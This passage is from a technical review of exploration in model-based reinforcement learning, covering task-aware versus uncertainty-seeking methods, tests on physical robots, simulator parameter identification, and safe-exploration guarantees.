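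The agent that just attempted the task did at least as well as the maximum-uncertainty agent on every task except the cartpole. On the plasma task, it also needed fewer transitions than BARL. Seeking out uncertainty can therefore be worse than not trying to explore, if attempting the task already takes the agent through the states that matter.

To find out why the baseline failed on the reacher, Mehta and colleagues compared the models from one run of each method. The baseline's model was much more accurate on points drawn at random from the whole space, but BARL's was much more accurate on the states that the controller used for planning, and only BARL's controller could do the task. They report the same pattern on other tasks. Each controller planned with its own model, so the two models did not face exactly the same planning states. Still, the baseline clearly hadn't failed for lack of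 general knowledge about the arm, but had learned less than BARL about the movements the task required.

BARL may have had another advantage on the reacher. Random points cover the task's ten-dimensional space of states and actions poorly, so the researchers drew BARL's 1,000 candidates from the sampled best trajectories instead. If the baseline chose among uniformly random points, some of the gap comes from the candidates rather than the score.

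### TIP and data collected along a trajectory

The baseline could also query states that the arm would never reach in practice. An agent that has to travel can't do that, which might keep it closer to useful states. In 2022 Mehta and colleagues adapted BARL to this setting. Their new algorithm, TIP (Trajectory Information Planning), samples the best trajectories in the same way, but scores a whole sequence of actions at once. Let $\Sigma$ be the joint covariance of the predicted states along the plan, and $\Sigma_j$ the same covariance after adding the $j$-th best trajectory to the data. The score is

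$$\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma_j.$$

TIP explores by MPC with this score. Once exploration is over, it plans for reward alone.

The closest comparison is DIP, which maximises only the first term, the information about the dynamics as a whole. DIP uses the same GP and planner as TIP, and its score also corrects for double counting. A simpler version adds up the uncertainty at each step without the correction. The numbers of observations needed, again medians of five runs, were:

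| Task | TIP | DIP | DIP, summed | Attempting the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 | 46 |
| Cartpole | 131 | 161 | 141 | 201 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 131 | 76 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | >500 | >500 | >500 |
| Reacher | 251 | >1,000 | >1,000 | 751 |

TIP was the fastest on all five tasks, so the objection also holds for an agent that plans its route. DIP needed six times as many observations as TIP to control the plasma pressure, but only about a quarter more on the cartpole.

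Exploration sometimes needed less data when the agent had to travel to each state instead of querying it freely. In this study, the free-query baseline needed 56 observations to solve the pendulum task, while DIP needed 36. The baseline had not solved the plasma-pressure task after 1,000 observations. On the cartpole, however, it needed 121 observations and DIP needed 161.

The correction for double counting, which speeds up TIP, made DIP slower on the cartpole and plasma-pressure tasks. This could be chance, since there were only five runs. Collecting information more efficiently may also help an agent little if the information is about the wrong states.

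The harder plasma task, which also involves plasma rotation, is weaker evidence for the objection. The agent that used the same GP to attempt the task also failed, so DIP's failure can't be due only to ignoring the reward. BARL failed within 500 queries too, even though it measures the same kind of information as TIP and can query anywhere. Mehta and colleagues suggest that BARL searched less effectively by picking the best of a random set of points than TIP did by planning. PETS, an older agent that pursues reward with an ensemble of neural networks, solved the task in 400 steps.

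The models again differed in where they were accurate. TIP's model had the lowest error on the points its planner used, but not on points spread evenly over the state space.

### Open-loop control and ordinary Bayesian optimisation

Mehta and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent fixes all its actions in advance and can't react to what happens. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can handle such tasks without a dynamics model. It treats the whole action sequence as the input and the total reward as the output, and uses an acquisition function to choose the next sequence. They compared it with open-loop versions of the other methods on the lava path and two problems that involve steering a nonlinear system to a target. The numbers of time steps needed were:

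| Task | TIP | DIP | Attempting the task | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nonlinear system | 41 | 51 | 91 | 210 |
| Second nonlinear system | 51 | >200 | 61 | 60 |
| Lava path | 41 | 101 | 101 | >2,000 |

Bayesian optimisation uses only the total reward from each trial, while a dynamics model is trained on every step. On the lava path, a plan has 20 steps with two forces each, so the optimiser searches over 40 numbers. The model-based agents also have the reward function, which the optimiser must infer from total rewards. Even so, Bayesian optimisation was almost as fast as TIP on the second nonlinear system, where DIP failed. A dynamics model is therefore a large advantage on some tasks, but an agent can lose that advantage by collecting the wrong data.

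### Tasks that nobody has specified yet

The argument for maximum-variance exploration is that BARL and TIP need the reward function before they collect any data. Changing the reward changes the best trajectories, and so changes which observations are informative. BARL's large errors at random points didn't matter for the reacher task, but they could matter for a later task that passes through those points. Neither study tested a model on a second task. In a test that did, OpAX's data led to much better results on unseen tasks than data from an agent that had pursued a reward. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* uses a similar test, in which the exploring agent never trains on its attempts at the later tasks.

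But a task can include more than one goal. In the harder plasma problem, each episode sets new targets for pressure and rotation, and TIP learns to handle all of them. The agent needs to know the range of possible targets in advance, but not the particular targets for each episode.

Data collected for a task may not even be enough for another agent to learn the same task. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained world-model agents on 31 tasks, then gave each agent's data to new agents that could not collect their own. In a simple maze, the first agent reached the goal, but two new agents trained on its data did not. Their policies led them to places the first agent had rarely visited, where the world model was wrong, and they could not collect new data to correct it. Across many tasks, agents trained this way did worse than the agents that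 collected the data. Adding exploration data reduced the problem, and Chen and colleagues recommend collecting it alongside expert demonstrations. Their first agents simply pursued reward, so the results don't show how well data from BARL or TIP would serve another agent.

### What small GP benchmarks can show

Mehta and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of the score well, because the main competing methods share a model and a planner. They show that reducing uncertainty about the dynamics and learning to control a system are different goals, and that the difference can matter even with two state dimensions. They provide less evidence about how large the difference is on other tasks, since the tasks tested have at most ten state dimensions and each median comes from five runs. The 2022 study also used a simulated plasma, a neural network trained on 1,479 past experiments at the DIII-D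 reactor in San Diego.

In a larger system, a good policy may visit an even smaller share of the state space, which would strengthen the case for exploring with the task in mind. But BARL and TIP also become harder to run, because they have to sample complete versions of the dynamics and plan in each one. On the reacher, BARL took about four minutes to choose a query early in training, and longer as data accumulated. At that speed, 251 queries take more than 16 hours of computing. That much computing is reasonable if each query is itself an hour-long simulation, but not if the simulator is fast.

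Irrelevant observations may matter less with enough data. Plan2Explore nearly matched a task-trained agent on its main tasks, but it explored for millions of steps, while the GP methods here had at most about 1,500.

### Adding uncertainty to the task reward

BARL and TIP use the reward only to work out which trajectories matter. An easier way to bring in the task is to pursue reward and uncertainty at the same time. In Ball and colleagues' method, the agent trains its policy inside an ensemble to maximise

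$$(1-\lambda)\sum_t r_t+\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{sd}(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\mathrm{sd}(r_t)$ is its standard deviation across the ensemble. The weight $\lambda$ never exceeds 0.5, so that the reward continues to guide exploration.

The bonus measures uncertainty about the reward, not about the next state. If a pendulum earns reward for height, and the models disagree about its speed but agree about its height, the agent gets no bonus. In a comparison over 100,000 steps, the reward-based bonus scored 390 on the half-cheetah, compared with 319 for a bonus based on the next state. The scores were 620 and 549 on a one-legged hopper, 238 and 214 on the ant, and almost equal on a simulated swimmer. These medians of ten runs support the objection in systems too large for the GP methods. But if every model predicts zero reward, the reward-based bonus can't guide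 the agent towards a reward it has never seen, because the models don't disagree.

Ball and colleagues let the algorithm choose $\lambda$ before each round of data collection, and it increasingly chooses values that produced data the model predicted badly. The agent also stops collecting data early if the new data resemble what it already has. The complete method beat both a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 and an agent with no bonus, although all three were about equal on the swimmer by the end. The bonus accounted for only part of the gain. Removing it but keeping the early stopping lowered the score by 36% on the swimmer and 18% on the half-cheetah, but only 6% on the ant and 3% on the hopper. On the hopper, improvement tended to be slower when uncertainty had more weight.

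A bonus can also make results worse. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) applies one each time the agent acts. The agent creates several alternatives by adding random noise to its policy's action, then picks the one with the highest sum of expected long-term reward and the models' disagreement. The disagreement covers only the next step, so the agent doesn't plan towards uncertainty further away. The agent also learns less from imagined data where the models disagree.

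The full method beat MBPO, the algorithm it modifies, on three of four simulated bodies and matched it on the fourth, the half-cheetah. The agent with the bonus alone did as well as the full method on a humanoid but worse than MBPO on a two-legged walker. The researchers suggest that the humanoid requires more exploration.

### Setting the weight automatically

A good weight is hard to choose in advance because reward and disagreement have different units, and disagreement shrinks as data come in. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, adjust the weight during training. Their agent keeps a copy of its policy that changes more slowly. The weight on information rises when the current policy's actions are expected to yield less information than the copy's, and falls when they are expected to yield more. The agent learns its policy only from real experience and uses the ensemble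 only to calculate the bonus.

They compared this with three other ways of using an intrinsic reward:

- Explore by disagreement for the first quarter of training, then pursue only the task reward.
- Add a bonus with a fixed weight throughout.
- Adjust the weight so that the agent earns at least as much task reward as one without a bonus.

MaxInfoRL did best overall, although some of the other methods matched it on individual tasks. The differences were clearest when the researchers penalized the agent for large actions. Without good exploration, such an agent tends to learn to do almost nothing, because it is penalized for moving and has not yet found the reward that would make up for it. The third method, which soon reduced its bonus to zero, did poorly, as did the fixed weight. Exploring first worked better than either, but Sukhija and colleagues had tuned the length of the exploration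 phase by hand. A separate exploration phase can be a good choice even for a single task, if someone knows how long it should last.

In its neural-network experiments, the SOMBRL agent uses the same tuning rule instead of the weight from its proof. Sukhija and colleagues added its bonus to Dreamer and found little difference on most image-based tasks. The bonus helped on a task of spinning an object with a finger and in the Atari game Venture, where Dreamer alone never scored. In a racing-car simulation, they made the reward gradually sparser. The bonus made no difference when rewards were frequent, but with very sparse rewards the agent without it failed completely. Frequent rewards already guide an agent to useful states, so the uncertainty bonus helps less.

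### Newer ways of bringing in the task

*Optimistic World Models* (2026) builds optimism into the model's training. The training fits the model to real data and also pushes its predictions towards outcomes with high reward, so the model predicts favourable results and the agent tries to reach them.

*Poke and Strike* (2025) keeps a separate exploration phase but adapts it to the task. The method uses a trained task policy to identify which of an object's physical properties matter, and rewards the exploration policy for movements that reveal them. The robot explores until its uncertainty about those properties falls below a threshold, then begins the task. Training requires examples for which the true properties are known.

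Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, ask whether an observation will be useful later on the same route. Their simulated off-road vehicle has a basic physics model and learns the effects of terrain with GPs. Its planner samples many possible routes. For each one, it calculates how much an observation at an early point $p$ would reduce the variance at a later point $q$:

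$$\frac{\Sigma(q,p)^2}{\Sigma(p,p)+\sigma^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the GP's covariance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For the two correlated states in the earlier example of double counting, the reduction is 0.74. If the later terrain is nothing like the earlier terrain, it is close to zero, however uncertain the model is at $p$. The planner then gives more weight to routes that are good for the task.

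In the two reported comparisons, the vehicle reached its goal 19.3 and 27.4 percentage points more often than one that learned only from what it happened to encounter. It also did better than vehicles that sought information without regard to the task. Because the method reuses routes the planner has already sampled, it can choose 20 actions per second on a single graphics card, far faster than TIP. The simulated conditions were favourable, since there was no noise and the vehicle had a map of the terrain types and slopes ahead.

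## Experiments on physical robots

Physical robots collect data more slowly than simulators, which can run for millions of steps and restart an episode instantly. Someone also has to pick up any objects the robot knocks off the table. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, 40,000 steps on a real arm took 12 hours. At that pace, the 3.5 million steps that Plan2Explore used in simulation would take more than six weeks of continuous operation.

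Physical robots also break the assumption, used in the equations so far, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus noise. Motors and air valves respond late, so a command can still be moving the robot after the next one has been sent. Sensors misread the state, which causes errors in both the model's inputs and the outcomes it has to predict. Parts wear and surfaces change, so old data gradually become misleading. In *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm played shuffleboard on a waxed board, and every shot moved some of the wax and slightly changed the friction.

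### A Sawyer arm that learned to touch objects

Pathak and colleagues tried the gradient version of their method on a Sawyer, a commercial robot arm with seven joints. A fixed camera recorded colour and depth. As in the simulated version of the task, the policy chose a single push or grasp from each image, and the ensemble predicted features of the next image. These features came from a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, so the ensemble didn't have to work from raw pixels.

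Each run began with three objects on the table, few enough that random actions would usually miss them. A person replaced the objects after 100 interactions, or sooner if the arm had cleared the table. The researchers used 20 objects for training and kept 10 others for testing. They tested each method's policy as it stood after 700 interactions, giving it 80 actions and resetting the table after every ten.

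The disagreement policy touched the unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions (roughly 54 of 80), compared with 17% (14 of 80) for random actions and 1% (1 of 80) for a policy trained on prediction error. The gap between the disagreement policy and random actions is too large to be chance in the test itself, although another training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence about disagreement because the prediction-error policy learned with REINFORCE, the slower training method in the simulated task, while the disagreement policy followed the gradient of its reward. The prediction-error policy also did far worse than random actions, so its training had probably collapsed, as Pathak and colleagues suspect.

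The researchers detected contact by checking whether the camera image had changed. A high contact rate means that the policy had learned where objects were and how to reach them, which it must do before it can learn to handle them. The rate doesn't measure whether grasps succeeded or how varied the pushes were. An arm that nudged the same block 54 times would score as well as one that touched objects in 54 different ways. The researchers also didn't use the learned models for a later task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the data made those models useful.

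### Mapping the movements of a soft arm

The soft-robot study tests that last point. Its real robot is a silicone arm with two segments and six air chambers. Inflating the chambers unequally bends the arm, and a motion-capture system tracks markers at the base, midpoint and tip. The state has 32 numbers. These include the previous pressure commands, which give the model some information about effects still under way. The action has six numbers, each setting the change in pressure for one chamber.

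The algorithm, SoftAE, combines OpAX's optimistic planner with an ensemble of five neural networks. It plans five steps ahead and replans once a second, because the air pressure and the silicone respond slowly. A faster controller regulates the pressures between plans. Each exploration run had 100 episodes of 200 steps and took about six and a half hours. The researchers compared SoftAE with random exploration and with H-UCRL, which trained on reaching one nearby target, and ran each method three times.

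All three methods reached the nearby target about equally well, since even random pressures produce plenty of data close to the arm's resting position. SoftAE did best on a second target near the edge of the arm's reach. All three models were then tested on the same 20 random targets. With SoftAE's model, the tip missed by 2 mm on average and 4.7 mm at worst, while H-UCRL's worst miss was 49 mm. The tip also traced a square and a figure of eight most accurately with SoftAE's model.

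Learning a model was worthwhile because there were several tasks. The researchers also tried soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a model. When the target changed every episode, SAC made no progress in 40,000 steps, twice the other methods' budget. With one fixed nearby target, SAC after 4,000 steps did about as well as H-UCRL, although the researchers ran this version just once.

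The figures for model error come from simulation, so for the real arm, better control is the only evidence that the model was better. The researchers checked predictions for a simulated soft arm on 17,451 transitions from movements towards 500 targets. SoftAE's error was 4.6 times smaller than random exploration's and 14 times smaller than H-UCRL's.

Even with five times as many episodes, random exploration still fell well short on the simulated arm's far target. But the random agent chose a new action at every step, so its pushes tended to cancel before the arm could bend far. The study did not include a random input that changes slowly, like the pink noise that performed nearly as well as a planning agent on the system with two valleys. Such an input might provide some of SoftAE's advantage without a planner.

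The comparison of planners also took place only in simulation. Across the arm, a swimming fish and a hopping leg, the optimistic planner gave more consistent and generally higher returns than planners that used the mean model or sampled models. On the arm, the differences were small until the researchers subtracted a penalty for effort from the exploration score, as the owner of a real robot might do to limit wear. With moderate penalties, the optimistic planner still found large bends, while the other two made only gentle movements and did much worse on the later tasks. With the largest penalty, some of the optimistic planner's runs failed in the same way.

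The real arm's tasks involved no obstacles. In simulation, a model trained on data from exploring empty space predicted that the arm would pass through a ball placed in its way, while a model trained on data from exploring with the ball present predicted the collision correctly. Six hours of exploration can therefore cover an arm's own movements but not objects placed beside it later.

### Exploration that stayed in simulation

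A soft arm is unlikely to damage itself by trying an unusual movement, but a car that seeks unfamiliar states will soon start to skid. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) wanted data on such skids and collected it with a simulated Land Rover on a large flat area.

The planner compared 5,000 one-second action sequences at a time. It rewarded high Jensen–Rényi divergence among the predictions of five networks, as well as holding 50 km/h and staying within the boundary. The car explored in 30-second trials, on the assumption that a human supervisor would take over before anything dangerous happened. It made at most 300 trials, or two and a half hours of driving.

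The resulting data covered a wider range of skids than data collected with random noise, a planner that looked only one step ahead, or a planner that sought total variance, including noise. The researchers then used the model trained on each dataset to drive a simulated race track with sharp corners, where the car had to drift to keep its speed. The model trained on the divergence data completed the most laps, and the one-step planner's model completed none. The model trained on total-variance data improved at first but got worse after 100 trials. Kim and colleagues suggest that its planner kept collecting repetitive records of ordinary driving. They used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much these results would vary with other seeds.

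Once exploration is over, the planner treats uncertainty as a cost, with a large extra penalty above a threshold. This cost includes noise, because an unpredictable state is dangerous whether or not more data would reduce the uncertainty. On a simulated off-road course, a planner that ignored uncertainty drove over high bumps and eventually overturned the car. With the penalties, the car slowed down or went around the worst bumps, and its highest roll rate fell from 2.46 to 1.56 radians per second.

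Kim and colleagues report that this cautious driving worked on real off-road test vehicles with laser scanners, but their paper contains no measurements from those drives. They tested exploration, which means deliberately driving into skids, only in simulators, including with a one-fifth-scale wheeled robot. Their work is good evidence that one model can serve both purposes in simulation.

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) uses exploration to train a vision model, also entirely in simulation. A robot arm with a humanlike hand moves in front of a fixed camera, and a network learns to compress and reconstruct the images. The agent earns reward for images the network reconstructs badly and for movements whose visual result a world model predicts badly. The second reward is a single model's prediction error rather than disagreement between models. After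 10 million steps, reconstruction error on new images was 14.5% lower with both rewards than with the first alone.

In that experiment, rewarding the raw prediction error led to large, jerky movements, because a big movement changes the image more and is harder to predict. On a real arm, this reward would probably have increased wear. The researchers obtained smoother movements and a better vision model by rewarding only error above the level they expected for the situation. Rewarding disagreement could also favor large movements if the networks' predictions differ more for them.

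### Correcting a simulator with a few real movements

An agent needs much less real data if it starts with a simulator that already models most of the physics. The simulator may have the right equations for how rigid objects slide and collide but the wrong value for friction or mass. Estimating such values from measurements is called system identification, and some movements give far better estimates than others.

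Suppose a robot arm has to estimate the coefficient of friction $\mu$ between a puck and a table. A puck pushed at speed $v$ slides a distance $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $\mu$ is about 0.1, a push at 1 metre per second sends the puck 51 cm, and a push at 0.2 metres per second sends it 2 cm. With a camera error of about 1 cm, the error in $\mu$ is about 0.002 for the faster push and about 0.05, half the value itself, for the slower one.

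Memmel and colleagues choose movements by this kind of sensitivity. Their simulator predicts the next state as $f_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ contains the unknown values, and they assume Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The Fisher information of an exploration policy $\pi$ is then

$$\mathcal I(\theta,\pi)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_h \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)^\top\Big].$$

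The gradient measures how much the predicted next state changes when a parameter changes. The trace of the inverse of this matrix is a lower limit on the total squared error of any unbiased estimate, so the policy should make that trace small. The true $\theta$ is unknown, so Memmel and colleagues average the trace over a range of plausible values. Disagreement between models would depend on the same gradients, but also on how uncertain each parameter currently is.

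The ASID algorithm trains the exploration policy in the uncorrected simulator and runs it once on the real robot. It then searches for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces the recorded movement, and trains a task policy in the corrected simulator. Exploration can succeed with a poor simulator because it needs less precision than the task. For example, the arm only has to hit a ball to produce data about its mass, but it has to use the right force to send the ball to a target.

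ASID ran on a real Franka arm in two tasks. In the first, the arm pushed a rod with an unknown mass distribution, then had to pick it up and balance it on a perch. ASID succeeded in six of nine attempts, while a policy trained on many randomly varied simulators, with no real data, failed in all nine. In the second task, shuffleboard, ASID succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other policy in three of ten. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time, so the rod task provides stronger evidence.

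Neither real task had a baseline that collected random data on the robot, so these results show only that real data helped. The evidence that the choice of movements mattered comes from ASID's simulations, where the rod tilted by 4 to 15 degrees on average after random exploration, depending on where its mass lay, and by less than 1 degree with ASID.

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) compared active exploration with random data on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They attached a 4.7 kg load to it, about a third of the robot's weight. Their method, SPI-Active, estimates the mass, balance and inertia of the body, and how much torque the motors lose under heavy load. It makes a first estimate from hand-designed motions and existing walking policies, then uses Fisher information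 to plan a second round of data collection.

The planner for the second round chooses a sequence of commands, such as speeds and gaits, for a walking policy that already works. It doesn't control the legs directly because a policy trained only to maximise information might move erratically. The planned commands still made the robot move faster and use more forceful gaits, including pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

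The researchers then trained task policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the robot. The table gives the error on each task, relative to a policy from the uncorrected simulator:

| Task on the real Go2 | Uncorrected, with wider random variation | After the first round | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
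| Follow tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The first round hardly helped with tilting, probably because its motions provided little information about the parameters that affect tilting. The second round, which used planned commands, helped with every task, but it also added data. To separate the effect of planning from that of extra data, Sobanbabu and colleagues repeated the forward jump after a second round of random commands instead. The jump after planned commands missed its target distance by 3.6 cm, less than the jump after random commands. They report this comparison only for the forward jump.

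### A few parameters or a whole dynamics model

SPI-Active describes the robot's body with ten numbers and adds one setting for each of three types of motor, while each of SoftAE's five networks has roughly 200,000 weights. This gap explains much of the difference in how much data they need, since one informative push can determine a friction coefficient for the whole table, but a network has to be trained on the arm's behavior in many different positions.

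A simulator also extrapolates better when its physics is right. In a simulated test by Memmel and colleagues, a network trained on 30 trajectories predicted that a ball would roll even though the arm had not touched it. In another test, the friction of one ball varied and three other balls served as distractions. Their explorer went to the ball with varying friction, while MAX spent time on all four because each could produce unfamiliar states. MAX was not given information about which ball's friction varied. Its wider search would be better if later tasks might involve any of the balls.

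Fitting a simulator's parameters cannot add physics that the simulator leaves out. Sobanbabu and colleagues compared several motor models on the real Go2. On the forward jump, modeling torque loss separately for each type of motor cut the error by 45% compared with assuming perfect motors. Better estimates of the body's mass would not have accounted for that loss. Learned dynamics models are most attractive for machines such as the soft arm, whose motion is hard to describe accurately enough with equations.

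### How the hardware tests compare

| Robot | Exploration data from hardware | Baselines on hardware | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer arm | 700 interactions | Random actions, prediction error | 80 actions per policy |
| Soft arm | 20,000 steps in each of three runs | Random actions, H-UCRL, SAC | 22 targets and two paths |
| Franka arm | One episode | Randomised simulators | 9 attempts with the rod, 10 at shuffleboard |
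| Go2 | Existing motions, then planned commands | Uncorrected and randomised simulators, random commands on one task | Four tasks |

The amounts of data are not directly comparable, because a Sawyer interaction is a complete push or grasp, while a soft-arm step lasts about a second. Only the soft-arm experiment involved planning several steps ahead to maximise disagreement and then using the learned model for new tasks. The direct hardware evidence for that full procedure is therefore three runs on one slow, flexible robot. None of the four studies compared disagreement with Fisher information on the same real robot.

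The experiments also limited exploration. The Sawyer could only push or grasp at points on a table, and on the Go2, the explorer could only send commands to an existing walking policy. Sobanbabu and colleagues also used their first round of identification on a humanoid, the Unitree G1, which reduced its error in following speed commands by 13%. They did not use active exploration on that robot, citing its many dimensions and safety-critical dynamics.

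## Proofs of safety: keeping an uncertainty-seeking agent within known limits

Sobanbabu and colleagues had good reason not to run their explorer on the humanoid. People who operate a robot try to stop it from falling, overheating or hitting things, so its past records contain little or no data on the states where that happens. A model trained on those records is very uncertain about such states, so a maximum-variance explorer scores them highest.

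The model is also least able to predict harm there. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, limit a learned model's error at a new state and action $z$ by

$$\text{error}(z)\;\le\;\min_i\big(e_i+L\,\|z-z_i\|\big),$$

where $z_i$ are the training inputs, $e_i$ is the model's error at each of them, and $L$ limits how quickly the error can change. The bound grows with distance from the data, much as a GP's variance does. Their planner stays within a fixed distance of the data for this reason, while an explorer heads the other way.

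*Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) compares agents with and without a bonus for epistemic uncertainty in a simulated maze where three bridges lead to the goal. An agent that pursued only the task settled on the safer lower bridge and ignored the dangerous middle one and the longer upper one. An agent with the bonus explored more of the maze as the bonus's weight rose. The bonus was meant to make later planning safer, since a cautious agent with too little data overestimates its uncertainty and may avoid places it could use.

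Optimistic planning can make an agent more likely to enter dangerous states. If the mean model predicts that a cart will stop short of an edge, an optimistic planner can choose a plausible version of the dynamics in which the cart rolls further, because the cart then covers more unfamiliar ground. The proof for OpAX, like many others, also assumes that the agent can be reset after every episode. A robot that has broken a leg can't be reset, so a bound that depends on many more episodes no longer applies.

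### A cart near an edge

Suppose a cart stands on a platform that ends at position 1.5. The agent can drive the cart to any position $x$, where an unknown drift pushes it once before the agent drives it back to 0. The agent models the drift with a GP whose mean is 0 and whose standard deviation is 0.5 before any data arrive. The correlation between the drifts at $x$ and $x'$ is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, a squared-exponential kernel of length 1. The agent has tried position 0 and observed no drift. Ignoring measurement noise, the standard deviation elsewhere is now

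$$\sigma(x)=0.5\sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}.$$

The model's uncertainty is 0 at the starting point, 0.34 at 0.8 and 0.47 at the edge, so an explorer with no constraints heads for the edge. If it stops at 1.4, then under the model, the drift has a 41% chance of carrying the cart over the edge.

A safety rule could require the predicted final position plus two standard deviations to stay below 1.5. The table gives this upper limit before and after the agent tests position 0.8 and again observes no drift:

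| Position to test | Upper limit before | Upper limit after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| 1.4 | 2.33 | 1.84 |

At first the rule allows a test at 0.8 but not at 1.0. After the result at 0.8, it also allows 1.0 and 1.2. If the agent then finds no drift at 1.2, it may go to 1.4. The agent still maximises variance, but only among positions the rule allows.

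The measured drift doesn't affect the GP's variance, but it does affect whether the rule allows a test. If the drift at 0.8 had been 0.4 towards the edge, the cart would have stopped at 1.2, still on the platform. The standard deviation at 1.0 would be the same as in the table's last column, but the predicted drift there would be 0.46 and the upper limit 1.58, so the rule would still forbid the test.

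A margin of two standard deviations is too small for a long series of tests. A test exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of sending the cart over the edge, and if the risks are independent, 50 such tests have a 68% chance of doing so at least once. Proofs of safety therefore use wider intervals that hold for all tests at once.

### Safe sets

The same reasoning works for systems with many dimensions. The agent keeps a safe set of states from which it can be shown, with high probability, to stay within its safety constraints. It judges safety pessimistically, accepting a plan only if the plan satisfies the constraints under every version of the dynamics that it still considers plausible. When it estimates how informative the plan is, it can be optimistic and use whichever of those versions leads to the most uncertain states.

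The agent also needs a way back from any state it visits. A cart might roll onto a ledge down a slope that is too steep to climb back up. Its exploration would end there even if the ledge were safe, and if the ledge later turned out to be unsafe, the cart could not leave.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes how to update the safe set in an environment with discrete states. The agent starts with a given safe set and uses a GP to find further states that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate. It removes any from which it could not safely return to the current safe set, then any that it could not safely reach. The remaining states become the new safe set. The agent repeats the calculation with optimistic estimates to find the states that might be safe. If a state is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one, more data could show whether it is safe.

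### Robust optimisation for linear systems

In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues studied the cooling of Google's data centres, where the air temperature must stay below a limit. They assume linear dynamics, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\xi_t$, with unknown matrices $A$ and $B$ and Gaussian noise $\xi_t$. They also assume the operators know one action that keeps the system safe if the agent applies it continuously. In a data centre, this means running the fans and the cooling water at very high levels, which is expensive.

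The agent estimates $A$ and $B$ from its data and computes a radius $\varepsilon$ within which the true matrices lie with high probability. It accepts an action only if the action is safe under every pair of matrices within that radius. This is easy to check for one step. If $z$ is the state and action written as a single vector, the worst-case temperature is the estimated model's prediction plus $\varepsilon\|z\|$. With a prediction of 0.8, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\|z\|=3$, the worst case is 0.95, so the agent accepts the action if the limit is 1.

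An agent that checks only one step ahead can still reach a state where it can no longer avoid breaking the limit. Lu and colleagues give an example with two state variables, which one can think of as a temperature $T$ and heat $h$ that has yet to arrive. The next temperature is $T/2+h$, and the next value of $h$ is whatever heating the agent applies. The temperature starts at 0.5, $h$ starts at 0, and the temperature limit is 1. If the agent applies one unit of heating, the temperature falls to 0.25, which is within the limit. But $h$ is now 1, so the next temperature will be 1.125 whatever the agent does.

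The algorithm therefore checks whole trajectories. It takes all actions within a distance $\delta$ of the known safe one and looks for the sequence of those actions, and the plausible matrices, that would produce the highest temperature. If the temperature stays below the limit even in this worst case, the agent may take any of these actions in any order. The algorithm doubles $\delta$ until the test fails, then narrows down the largest safe value. As data come in, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and the agent can try a wider range of actions. The algorithm can also create new safe regions around actions on the boundary of existing ones.

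Lu and colleagues tested this on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables and two controls, fan speed and water flow. After 20,000 steps, or about a week of operation, the model's error was 0.0045 with up to 14 safe regions and 0.0075 with one. The agent chose its actions at random within these regions, but a planner that maximises variance could use the same regions.

The method is very cautious. When the possible error in the matrices exceeded about 2% of their size, only the known safe action passed the test. The error bound the agent used was also four to five times its actual error. Yet the experiments did not meet the strictest definition of safety. A provable bound on the worst case was too loose, so the algorithm searches for the worst case numerically and could miss it. The tests also required only the expected temperature, not the temperature in every run, to stay below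 the limit.

Robust methods also exist for nonlinear systems. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) computes which starting states are safe given what is known about the dynamics, then fits a polynomial model to trajectories that begin in those states. When only the next step has to be safe, it can describe the set of safe starting states exactly. When the system must stay safe indefinitely, it finds a smaller set that includes no unsafe states but leaves out some safe ones.

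### Reachable sets and a separate exploration phase

A robot that picks up an unfamiliar payload may not be able to plan a safe route to its goal until it knows how heavy the payload is. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) have the robot explore near its starting point until it can plan such a route.

The model multiplies a set of learned features by weights. The features are trained in advance on many related systems, such as simulated robots with different payloads, and the robot adjusts only the weights during operation. From its data, the robot computes a confidence set that, with high probability, contains the true weights at every step of the task.

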